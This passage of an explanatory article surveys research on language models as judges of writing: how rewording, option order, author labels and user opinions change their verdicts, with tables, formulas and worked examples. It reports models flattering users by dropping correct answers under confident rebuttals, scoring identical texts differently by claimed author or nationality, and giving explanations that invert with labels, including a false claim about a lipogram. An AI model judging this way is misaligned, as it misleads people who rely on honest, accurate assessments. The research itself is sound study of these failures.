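$\Delta$ is zero when the wording makes no difference and negative otherwise. If a judge always says yes under one wording and always no under the other, $\Delta$ is −1. If a rewording moves the chance of a yes from 70% to 40%, $\Delta$ is only −0.09, because the formula squares the shift. Two runs under the same wording already disagree often, so the rewording adds little disagreement.

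The study tested 25 judges from eight developers on 880 items with existing human labels. The averages below leave out any result where a judge's verdicts on identical prompts agreed less than 90% of the time.

| Task | Form of verdict | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is factually correct | yes or no | 5.7 points |
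| Choose the better of two chatbot responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Models from the same developer tend to behave alike, so the 25 judges aren't 25 independent tests. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could confidently conclude that the loss exceeded 2 points only for coherence and factual correctness. They chose the 2-point threshold after seeing some of the results.

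Agreement on the coherence ratings fell so much partly because a five-point scale offers more chances to disagree. When the researchers reduced each rating to "high" (4 or 5) or "low" (1 to 3), agreement fell by 7.4 points instead of 18.1. Most of the disagreements on the full scale changed the rating by one point. An assistant that rates a novel out of ten will therefore probably look less consistent than one that only says whether it is good.

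Subtracting the rate at which ratings change under identical wording isolates the effect of rewording, but it can make an unstable judge look steady. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 38% of its coherence ratings when the wording changed and 33% when it didn't. That difference is about 5 percentage points, compared with 21 for Haiku, yet Haiku's ratings matched across wordings far more often. For someone who asks an assistant about the same book twice in different words, the total rate of disagreement matters, whatever its cause.

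*JudgeSense* also gives some evidence about newer models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks. Its coherence ratings matched 84.0% of the time across wordings and 90.2% on identical prompts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 73.6% and 91.6%, though it ran at its default temperature because it does not accept a setting of 0. Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones. The 16 included no OpenAI models. Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, but they measured how well the two models agreed with each other, which doesn't show how GPT-5.1 responds to rewording.

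How a model receives its prompts can greatly affect its consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues retested Haiku through an agent harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent, which sent the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. Agreement between Haiku's coherence ratings dropped from 99.8% to 68.4% on identical prompts and from 79.2% to 56.0% across wordings. This is one model in one harness, but it suggests that tests using direct, isolated calls may overstate the consistency of the same model inside a product.

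The main weakness of *JudgeSense* is that nobody independently checked whether its paired instructions were equivalent. An automatic audit confirmed only that both instructions in a pair allowed the same answers and that neither reversed the question. Bellibatlu and colleagues published the wordings, and some seem to mean the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also note a similar finding by Yagubyan, whose two judges changed their majority verdict in a quarter of cases when equivalent instructions replaced the original ones. A change in the majority is less likely to be noise than a change in one run.

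### Asking the opposite question

Another way to test a verdict is to ask the opposite question. A consistent judge that says yes to "is the solution conventional?" should say no to "is the solution unconventional?"

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model judge solutions to problems that call for using everyday objects in unintended ways. When they replaced "conventional" with "unconventional" in the question, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones on the same solutions, and the overall balance of verdicts changed. A tendency to answer yes, or to favour whichever label the question mentions, could produce this result.

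Random variation between runs could alone account for the 20% contradiction rate. In a separate check, Lu and colleagues gave 20 of these problems to Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times each, and only 40% received the same verdict in all three runs. By the same arithmetic as for Qwen3's three runs, two runs of the same prompt disagreed on at least 60% × 2/3, or 40%, of the problems, which is twice the rate of contradiction between the opposite questions. The check was small and may have used a different prompt, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The shift in the overall balance is better evidence of a wording effect, because random variation should not push verdicts consistently in one direction.

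The wording is also a problem, because a person might reasonably call a solution neither conventional nor unconventional, just as a novel can be neither good nor bad. Answering no to both questions would then be consistent, though answering yes to both would be harder to defend.

### Combining several wordings

Since no single wording is reliably best, an obvious response is to use several. The earlier formula for a judge's score can be extended with a term for the wording, $d_{ip}$, which is the effect of wording $p$ on the score for work $i$:

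$$s_{ipr} = q_i + b + c_i + d_{ip} + e_{ipr}$$

The other terms are as before. Averaging over different wordings reduces both the wording effect and the noise, $e_{ipr}$, but not the judge's biases, $b$ and $c_i$.

Subasic and colleagues compared combined scores with human ratings on three datasets:

| Dataset | Original wording | Best single wording | Average of five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
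| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Averaging improved all three correlations. Taking the most common score worked less well, with correlations of 0.47, 0.44 and 0.44, and on two of the datasets it did worse than the original wording alone. This makes sense for scores on a scale, because the most common score doesn't reflect how high or low the others are.

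A stricter method, which accepts a score only if more than half the wordings produce it, had the highest correlations, at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But it appears to drop the cases with no majority, which are probably the hardest to judge, so its correlations can't be compared fairly with the others. Dropping hard cases also doesn't help someone who wants a verdict on one particular manuscript.

Subasic and colleagues did not compare five wordings with five runs of the same wording, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging more than once. At a temperature near 0, reruns agreed so closely that they would probably have added little. The comparison could turn out differently at the higher temperatures that assistants often use.

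Using five wordings takes five times as many runs as using one. To reduce this, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the conversation and the instruction, whether a first verdict would match the majority. It correctly identified 85% of the verdicts that needed more wordings and 69% of those that didn't. They estimate that using the classifier takes about two runs per verdict, but their calculation assumes that no first verdict needs more wordings. On scales, only 44% of first verdicts matched a majority, and using that share raises the estimate to about three runs.

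### The swap test

A judge that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent, however the question is worded. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* placed the correct option first in every pair, so such a judge would also have seemed accurate. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version after review. The new version presents every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" is right exactly half the time.

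Presenting a pair in both orders is known as a swap test. Suppose a model compares two stories many times. Story A wins 70% of runs when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Its average support is

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.40}{2} = 0.55$$

and moving it from second place to first raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. A user who happens to name story A first will probably hear that A is better, and one who names it second will probably hear the opposite. Asking only in one order, even a hundred times, would not reveal this.

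Now suppose someone runs each order just once. There are four possible results:

| | A wins when second (40%) | B wins when A is second (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins when first (70%)** | A wins both times: 28% | The first story wins both times: 42% |
| **B wins when A is first (30%)** | The second story wins both times: 12% | B wins both times: 18% |

The verdict flips in 42% + 12% = 54% of such tests. A model with no position bias that picks story A 55% of the time would still flip in 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of them. When the two stories are closely matched, the flip rate therefore barely distinguishes a model with position bias from one whose choice varies from run to run.

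The direction of the flips is much more informative. Subtracting the flips that favour second place from those that favour first gives 42% − 12% = 30%, which is exactly the position effect. This works for any pair of probabilities. If $a_1$ is A's chance of winning in first place and $a_2$ its chance in second, and the two runs are independent, then

$$a_1(1-a_2) - (1-a_1)a_2 = a_1 - a_2$$

A researcher can estimate the average position effect by testing many pairs once in each order, but can't calculate it from a single swap. Across many pairs, random flips cancel out because they are as likely to favour the first position as the second.

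### How often order changes the verdict

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge 1,120 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The models could also declare a tie. The researchers counted a result as inconsistent unless the models preferred the same answer or declared a tie both times, so a change from a win to a tie was inconsistent. The inconsistency rates were 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

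Feng and colleagues present these rates as evidence of position bias, but they didn't subtract the disagreement that reruns would produce. Order must still have influenced Llama's verdicts, because its rate of 76.2% is clearly higher than reruns alone could explain. A judge that ignored order would be expected to be inconsistent at most two-thirds of the time, which is the rate for choosing at random among "A", "B" and "tie". For Gemini and Qwen, reruns could in principle explain the whole rate.

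The main experiment used 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six. Inconsistency was about three times as high on the hard version, and even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Inconsistency rates changed little with temperature, which suggests random sampling was not the main cause. Both judges are now more than a year old.

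The order effects in *JudgeSense* seem much smaller. Because every pair appears in both orders, a judge without position bias should pick the first option half the time. The median judge picked it 51.8% of the time when choosing between passages and 50.4% when choosing between chatbot responses. The average position effect is twice the distance from 50%, or about 4 points for passages and 1 point for chatbot responses. The highest rate for any judge on either task was 60%, an effect of 20 points.

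The studies' results probably differ in large part because of the pairs they used. In *JudgeSense*, human assessors had rated one passage fully relevant and the other not relevant at all, and the chatbot responses came from comparisons with a clear human majority. Order is less likely to change a verdict when one option is plainly better. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite a study by Shi and colleagues of twelve judges and more than 100,000 comparisons, in which position bias was strongest when the options were close in quality. An average near 50% can also hide biases toward the first option on some pairs and toward the second on others.

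A simple model shows why close pairs suffer most. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe each comparison with two numbers: $\theta$, the judge's preference for work A, and $\beta$, its bias towards whatever comes first. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's:

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = 2\theta + 2\beta \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

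The preference has the same sign in both equations because the works haven't changed, while the bias changes sign with the order. Adding and subtracting the equations separates them:

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}{4} \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{4}$$

For the two stories, the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. This gives a preference of 0.11 and a position bias of 0.31, so position influenced the verdict nearly three times as much as the stories did. If the same judge compared another pair in which A would win 95% of runs without position bias, A would win about 97% when listed first and 91% when listed second, so the same bias would change the result by 6 points instead of 30.

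None of these studies set out to test the effect of swapping two arguments or the two sides of a debate. A researcher could use the swap test unchanged on two separate essays. A debate is harder to test because the second speaker often replies to the first. Reversing the speeches would change what the replies mean, so a different verdict could be justified.

### Inconsistent preferences among several works

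A judge can pass the swap test on every pair and still have no coherent ranking, for example by preferring novel A to B, B to C and C to A. Feng and colleagues looked for such contradictions by having judges compare all 15 pairs among six answers. They then counted the fewest preferences that would have to change to make the rest fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

They attribute many of the contradictions to what they call situational preference, in which a judge applies different standards to different pairs. A model might, for instance, compare novels A and B on their prose, B and C on their plots, and C and A on their originality. Each choice could be reasonable on its own, but the three together would not show which novel is best.

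If this explanation is right, setting the standards in advance should make the verdicts more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had the judges write their own criteria before comparing the answers, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1% and contradictions within rankings fell by 11.0%. Panels of several models improved performance by up to 15%, and more reasoning helped only slightly. None of these changes removed most of the inconsistency.

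### Ties, averages and corrections

A common remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and count the result as a tie if the verdict changes. With the two stories in the example, A would win 28% of these double comparisons, B would win 18% and 54% would be ties. This prevents position alone from deciding the winner in most cases, and a high rate of ties fairly describes a nearly even contest. In the lopsided example, where A wins 97% of runs when listed first and 91% when listed second, A would win 89% of the double comparisons and 11% would be ties.

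With this method, a single pair of matching verdicts can still be luck, as it would be for many of the 46% of close comparisons that produce a winner. A tie created this way could mean that the works are equally good, that the judge strongly favours one position, or that it would have changed its verdict on a rerun. With a judge as inconsistent as Llama 3 8B, the rule would turn at least half of all comparisons into ties, and those ties would mainly reflect the judge's inconsistency.

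Letting the judge declare a tie helps because, as Zhang and colleagues show, forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge considers two works equal. If A wins 60% of forced choices, the judge may prefer A 60% of the time and B 40%. But the data would be identical if it preferred A 30% of the time, preferred B 20%, and saw no difference in the remaining 50%, splitting those choices 60:40 between A and B.

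Averaging several runs in each order keeps more information than turning flips into ties. It gives story A 55% support, close to the 55.5% that the log-odds model predicts without position bias, and shows how much the order matters. Each order must have the same number of runs. If 80% of the runs put story A first, its apparent support would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, and adding more runs in the same proportions would reduce the random error but not the bias.

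*BayesJudge* uses a statistical model to estimate a judge's position bias from many swapped pairs and remove it from each verdict. It also estimates how reliable individual human raters are. It gives a probability for each possible verdict, including a tie, and updates its estimates as new comparisons arrive. Zhang and colleagues recovered the known biases in artificial data and detected systematic order effects in judge models on real comparisons of summaries.

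The correction assumes that each judge has one fixed position bias, whatever it is comparing. If a model favours the first of two poems but the second of two long essays, a single estimate will be wrong for both. The estimate also applies only to a particular judge, so a new version of the model needs a new estimate. Researchers with thousands of comparisons can check for both problems, but someone comparing two manuscripts in a chat window has too little data to estimate the bias, and is better off asking several times in each order, in a fresh conversation each time.

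## Experiments that change what the model is told about the author or the user

A judge model whose verdicts stay the same across reruns, rewordings and swaps may still change its verdict when the prompt includes who wrote the work or what the user thinks of it. To measure this, researchers keep the text and the question fixed and change only that information. Attribution bias is a change in the verdict on the same work when the prompt names a different author. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want.

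Both are harder to diagnose than position bias, because an author's name or a reader's opinion is sometimes relevant.

### Queneau with the labels switched

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one dull anecdote 99 times, each in a different style, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney dialect. In the anecdote, a man argues with another passenger on a bus, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. They gave GPT-4 only Queneau's plainest version and a short instruction, such as to rewrite the story as science fiction.

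Judges saw the two texts side by side and chose the one that better matched the style, which is a narrower question than which text is better. Each of the 556 human participants saw five styles under one of three conditions. Some saw the texts marked only A and B. Others saw true labels, which said that one text was written by humans, Queneau and his translator, and the other was generated by GPT-4. The rest saw those labels swapped. Thirteen models did the same task, making each comparison three times.

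| Share choosing GPT-4's text | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, the models as a group had no preference, and the people slightly favored GPT-4. Labels moved both groups towards the text presented as human-written, and they moved the models 2.5 times as far. The effect, measured by Cohen's h (a standard scale for differences between two proportions), was 0.28 for people. For individual models, it ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the well-known models. Some models may have recognized Queneau's text under a false label because the book is famous, but that would have made the effect smaller.

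The original labels differed in more than whether the author was human or a machine. One named a celebrated author and used the word "written", while the other named a commercial product and used "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore tested the models again with two other pairs of labels: "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and the symmetrical "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Both pairs produced a bias of about the same size as before, so Queneau's prestige can't be the main cause. The pattern also stayed the same with the symmetrical labels at temperature 0.

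A second study tested whether the result was specific to GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote all 30 styles, and each then judged every model's texts against Queneau's under all three conditions, giving 17,596 valid judgments. The models chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The gap between true and reversed labels was 25.8 points overall and ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across pairs of judge and writer.

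In this second study the same model judged the same two texts under true and reversed labels, so its flips can be counted. It chose a different text in 32.5% of 5,846 such cases. As with the swap test, the direction of the flips helps to separate bias from noise. If $f_H$ is the share of cases in which the model chose the text labelled human both times, and $f_A$ the share in which it chose the text labelled AI both times, then

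$$f_H + f_A = 32.5\% \qquad f_H - f_A \approx 25.8\%$$

which gives about 29% for $f_H$ and 3% for $f_A$. Around nine flips in ten favored the human label, so random variation can explain only a small part of them.

### Opposite readings of the same features

The models also gave short reasons for their choices, and these changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney version spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's mostly uses standard spelling with words like "bloke" and "geezer". Models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with true labels and in 35 of 39 with reversed labels. Claude 3.5 Haiku praised Wright's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent" when the labels were true, while Claude Sonnet 4 called her text "nearly incomprehensible" when they were reversed. Those comments came from different models, but GPT-4o mini contradicted itself about Queneau's science-fiction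 version. It found the alien elements imaginative when the text was labelled as his and absurd when it was labelled as GPT-4's.

Dialect and science fiction are partly matters of taste, but a lipogram can be checked against its rule, which here forbids the letter "e". Wright's text keeps to the rule and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's lipogram in 23 of 36 runs when it was labelled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when it was labelled correctly. GPT-4o mini's output included the false claim that the text left out the letter throughout. People chose GPT-4's text less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under the correct one (12 of 31). The human samples are small, but they give no sign that people relaxed the rule for a human author.

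To see how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin had three language models sort the reasons into six kinds. They counted a reversal only if at least two of the three models agreed that the same kind of reason supported one text under true labels and the other text under reversed labels. Arguments about keeping to a formal rule reversed in 30.1% of cases, and arguments about vocabulary and genre did so at similar rates. Arguments about originality reversed in 13.1% of cases and those about clarity in 9.0%. Haverals and Martin suggest that when a text is plainly odd or hard to follow, a label has less effect on how a model describes it.

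At least one reason reversed in 96% of the cases where the choice changed, and in about 1% of the cases where it didn't. This is expected, since each model chose first and explained afterwards. Asking a model to explain its verdict afterwards is therefore a poor way to find out whether a label influenced it.

### Other texts and subtler labels

*Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026), published in the journal *Information*, tested judgments of quality rather than style matching. ChatGPT 4 wrote three children's stories in Italian in the manner of Roald Dahl. Four models each filled in a questionnaire about every story 100 times under each of three labels, for 3,600 questionnaires in all. The labels attributed the story to a human, to an AI (the true label) or to both working together.

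| Question | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it beautiful? (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Is it exciting? (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could it win a literary prize? (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should schools teach it? (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

The label changed scores on the prize question by 0.74 points, nearly a fifth of the scale, and scores on the beauty question by 0.42 points, or 7% of a longer scale. The prize question calls for a prediction about juries, so a lower score under the AI label is correct if juries are reluctant to honor AI-written stories. The change in beauty scores is harder to defend this way. Answers to factual yes-or-no questions barely changed. The models reported violence in 33.0% of questionnaires under the human label and 30.7% under the AI label.

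The 3,600 questionnaires measure the models' noise well, but they cover only three stories, so they are weak evidence of how the models would judge other stories. The judges were also small or old models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested a much weaker cue on newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four of Popov's unpublished texts from 0 to 10. Only the filename in the prompt changed, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Claude". Each model scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, enough to detect very small shifts in score.

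Compared with a neutral or human filename, an AI filename lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude. None of the three consistently gave higher scores to files with its own developer's name. These average differences are smaller than the variation between single runs, so a user who gets one answer would not notice them.

On individual texts the effects were larger and often pointed in opposite directions. When the filename named Claude instead of a rival, Claude's score rose by 0.75 points for an exam answer and fell by 0.56 for an extract from a book. Across all four texts the average was a fall of only 0.10. The earlier formula for a judge's score can show why this matters, with two new terms for the label:

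$$s_{ilr} = q_i + b + c_i + a_l + g_{il} + e_{ilr}$$

Here $a_l$ is the usual effect of label $l$, and $g_{il}$ is its additional effect on work $i$. Someone who knew $a_l$ could subtract it, but $g_{il}$ would remain. Popov estimates that the usual effect accounts for 57% of the variance due to labels for GPT-6.1 Sol, 62% for Gemini and only 19% for Claude. These shares are rough because they come from only four texts. In a follow-up with 90 AI-written texts, Popov again found that the effects of labels depended on the text, and also that the models somewhat preferred their own writing.

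In a small check on the exam answer, the way the text reached Claude changed its average score more than the name in the filename did. When the text came through OpenRouter, a Claude filename raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a different software harness the two scores were 5.57 and 5.58, and with uploaded files the Claude filename lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

Popov's small effects don't establish that newer models lack the bias found in the Queneau study. A filename is a weaker cue than a label reading "AI-generated", and the Queneau study's forced choices magnify slight changes in evaluation.

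### Opinions with a named source

Labels can also change how much a model agrees with a piece of writing. In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short opinion statements on each of 24 topics, from lockdowns to Taiwan's sovereignty. The same four models then each rated their agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the USA, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

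Average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer when no source was named. Naming a source sharply reduced agreement on some topics, but Germani and Spitale's statement that this alignment "breaks down" is too strong as a general description. Attributing a statement to a language model changed average agreement by less than one percentage point. Attributing it to "a person from China" had the largest overall effect, lowering DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points across all topics. The same label lowered agreement on international relations by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. It had no visible effect on environmental topics.

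In some individual cases, agreement fell to 0% when the prompt gave the author's nationality. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% rating was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare was 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when the person was American.

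Germani and Spitale think that the models judge the statement from the viewpoint they expect such an author to have. If so, the rating measures how typical the statement is of its supposed author, which has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. A statement that departs from the position of its author's government might even deserve more trust, since the author is at least not repeating that position.

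### When the user has a stake

In an early set of tests, reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had assistants give feedback on arguments and poems after users said that they liked the text, disliked it or had written it. This was one of four kinds of task, and all five assistants were consistently sycophantic across them. Sharma and colleagues traced part of this sycophancy to training. In data on which answers people prefer, an answer was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views. People and the preference models that stand in for them in training also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

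Those assistants are long out of date, and recent work has concentrated on factual questions, where a researcher can tell whether a model was wrong to change its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) with multiple-choice questions that they normally answered correctly. The prompt added a claim in favor of a wrong answer. All four models sometimes adopted that answer, and did so more often when the claim came from the user than from a neutral third party. Claims from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool had far more influence than claims from the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

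To test for flattery, Shapira and colleagues then told the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. So on factual questions, much of what looks like flattery may come from models giving too much weight to whatever the prompt contains. Feedback on a poem could work differently, because tact is a normal part of the task and there is no correct answer.

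In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their own writing with assistants that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. People with the objective assistant added 14.7 words on average, compared with 6.7 for those with a mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final texts did not differ significantly. The conversations were short, about three exchanges per task, and the results concern the users' revisions, not the accuracy of the assistants' verdicts.

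### A rebuttal or a comparison

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared presenting the same counterargument as the user's objection with presenting it as one of two answers to compare. Eight models reasoned step by step through multiple-choice questions from five datasets. For each model, Kim and Khashabi picked questions that another model had answered differently, aiming for a set in which the first model was right about half the time. When it was wrong, the other model's answer was always correct.

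In one version, the first model received the other model's full reasoning as a rebuttal in the same conversation. In the other, it received the question again with both answers side by side and had to choose the more accurate one. On average, models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time when the answers were side by side. Seven of the eight models adopted it more often as a rebuttal, by between 5 points (DeepSeek V3) and 30 points (Llama 3.3 70B). GPT-4o mini adopted it less often as a rebuttal (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

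Among other rebuttals, which gave no reasons, a formal request to assess the other answer succeeded in 24.1% of cases, while a blunt "The answer should be C" succeeded in 84.5%. Kim and Khashabi attribute the higher rate to the casual, assertive style. But the formal prompt also included an instruction to take the model's own earlier analysis into account, and the model could have read the blunt one as an instruction to change its answer.

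| Presentation | Changed a right answer | Changed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones in every presentation, so their changes weren't arbitrary. Whether giving way helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If $r$ is the share of disputed answers that were right, and $F_c$ and $F_i$ are the chances of changing a right and a wrong answer, the share that are right afterwards is

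$$r(1-F_c) + (1-r)F_i$$

This ignores cases in which the model switches to some third answer. With $r = 0.5$, as in the experiment, the result is 62% side by side, 61% after a full rebuttal and 59% after the blunt assertion, so even the blunt assertion improves on the starting point of 50%. With $r = 0.9$, the figures are 68%, 56% and 31%, so a confident but mistaken user can make a model that is usually right much less accurate.

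All of these questions had correct answers, but readers can use the same method when they disagree with a model's verdict on a novel. They can paste both opinions into a new conversation without saying whose they are, then repeat this in another new conversation with the order reversed.

### When a shift is reasonable

A judge that ignored every author and every objection would not be ideal either. Suppose a model's reading of a story is noisy, and the author's earlier work is a guide to how good the story is likely to be. A standard statistical estimate then combines the two:

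$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{reading} + (1-w) \times \text{author's average}$$

The weight $w$ is the reliability of a single reading among stories by the same author. With $w = 0.8$, a story that reads like a 6 gets 6.4 if its author averages 8, and 5.8 if its author averages 5. This difference of 0.6 is justified even though the text is the same. A noisier judge should rely more on the author's name.

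This defense doesn't fit the Queneau results well. It works only if the label predicts quality, but without labels the models chose human and AI texts about equally often, and people slightly preferred GPT-4's. An author's record also can't change how many times the letter "e" appears in a lipogram. And a reader who asks for a verdict on the text itself doesn't want the author's reputation included, even if including it makes the verdict a better prediction.

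Bayes' rule gives a similar account of the user's opinion:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{opinion})}{P(\text{weak} \mid \text{opinion})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{weak})} \times \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{weak})}$$

Suppose a model gives a story a 60% chance of being good, which is odds of 1.5, and a reader then says they dislike it. If such readers dislike 40% of good stories and 70% of weak ones, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.4/0.7 = 0.86, or a 46% chance. A fall from 60% to 46% is therefore reasonable, but a fall to 15% is not. If the author instead says they like the story, and authors like 90% of their good stories and 85% of their weak ones, the chance rises only from 60% to 61%. The author's approval is such weak evidence that a much warmer verdict after "I wrote this" would be hard to justify on these grounds. Softer wording could still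 be ordinary politeness, so a study needs to separate tone from evaluation.

In practice nobody knows these percentages for novels, and a researcher has to separate evidence from bias through the design of the experiment.

### Designs that separate evidence from bias

As a precaution, experimenters can vary the label independently of the true source. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* to find out whether models favor their own work. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so prose style could not reveal which model had chosen a set. The models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. When the sets had no labels, the models appeared to prefer their own, but this preference disappeared once the analysis allowed for the quality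 of the sets and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

Next, Chae and colleagues paired sets that a judge had rated about equally and added the label "your own selection" or "another language model", each true half the time. The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. Because both labels appeared on the same sets, differences in quality cannot explain the gap. Relative to the unlabelled scores, the first label raised ratings and the second lowered them.

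For a user's opinion, the key comparison is with the same opinion from somebody else. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for probabilities under three conditions: with no opinion, with a named third party's prediction and with the same prediction from the user. The tasks included moral judgments, which have no answer key. Whatever a model adds when the third party becomes the user counts as sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues measured the shifts in log-odds. Applied to a starting estimate of 60%, their averages for three of the models work out as follows:

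| Model | No opinion | Third party agrees | User agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 58% | 72% |

Most of GPT-4o mini's total shift also appears when the opinion is attributed to a third party, so the total may overstate its sycophancy. Llama's shift appears only when the opinion is attributed to the user. The comparison doesn't show whether the models were right to give the third party's opinion as much weight as they did. It may also underestimate sycophancy, because mentioning someone else's opinion can hint at the user's own.

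*BASIL* therefore has a second test, in which each model also estimates how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability implied by the model's own estimates, and the error is the difference between that probability and the model's actual answer. The test doesn't require a correct answer, so it could be used on novels, although a model with bad assumptions can still have zero error. Sycophancy sometimes reduced the error by accident, when a model had changed its answer too little and sycophancy pushed it further in the right direction.

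A design also has to include cases where the model should change its answer. Shapira and colleagues included questions that a model had answered wrongly, and had the user or a reliable source suggest the right answer. When these and the misleading suggestions were equally common, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. A test of sycophancy alone would strongly favour Opus, but would miss that it accepted only 27% of answers from a reliable source, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions against sycophancy had the same side effect, since the less a model gave way to users, the less it accepted from reliable sources.

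## Tests on poems, stories and pictures

Most of the verdicts discussed so far concerned chatbot answers, summaries and exam essays. Several researchers have instead given models poems, stories and pictures. They compared the models' verdicts with experts' scores, with other models' verdicts or with the standing of the magazine that printed a poem. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

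### Ninety poems in batches of fifteen

In 2015, Lamb, Brown and Clarke assembled 90 poems in three tiers of 30. The top tier came from *Poetry*, one of the most prestigious English-language poetry magazines, and the middle tier from magazines that pay $5 to $10 per poem. The bottom tier consisted of poems that had received no praise on a beginners' web forum where anyone can post. Readers without expertise tended to prefer the bottom tier. Their ratings of quality correlated with the tiers at −0.33, and their ratings of novelty had the best correlation, at 0.38.

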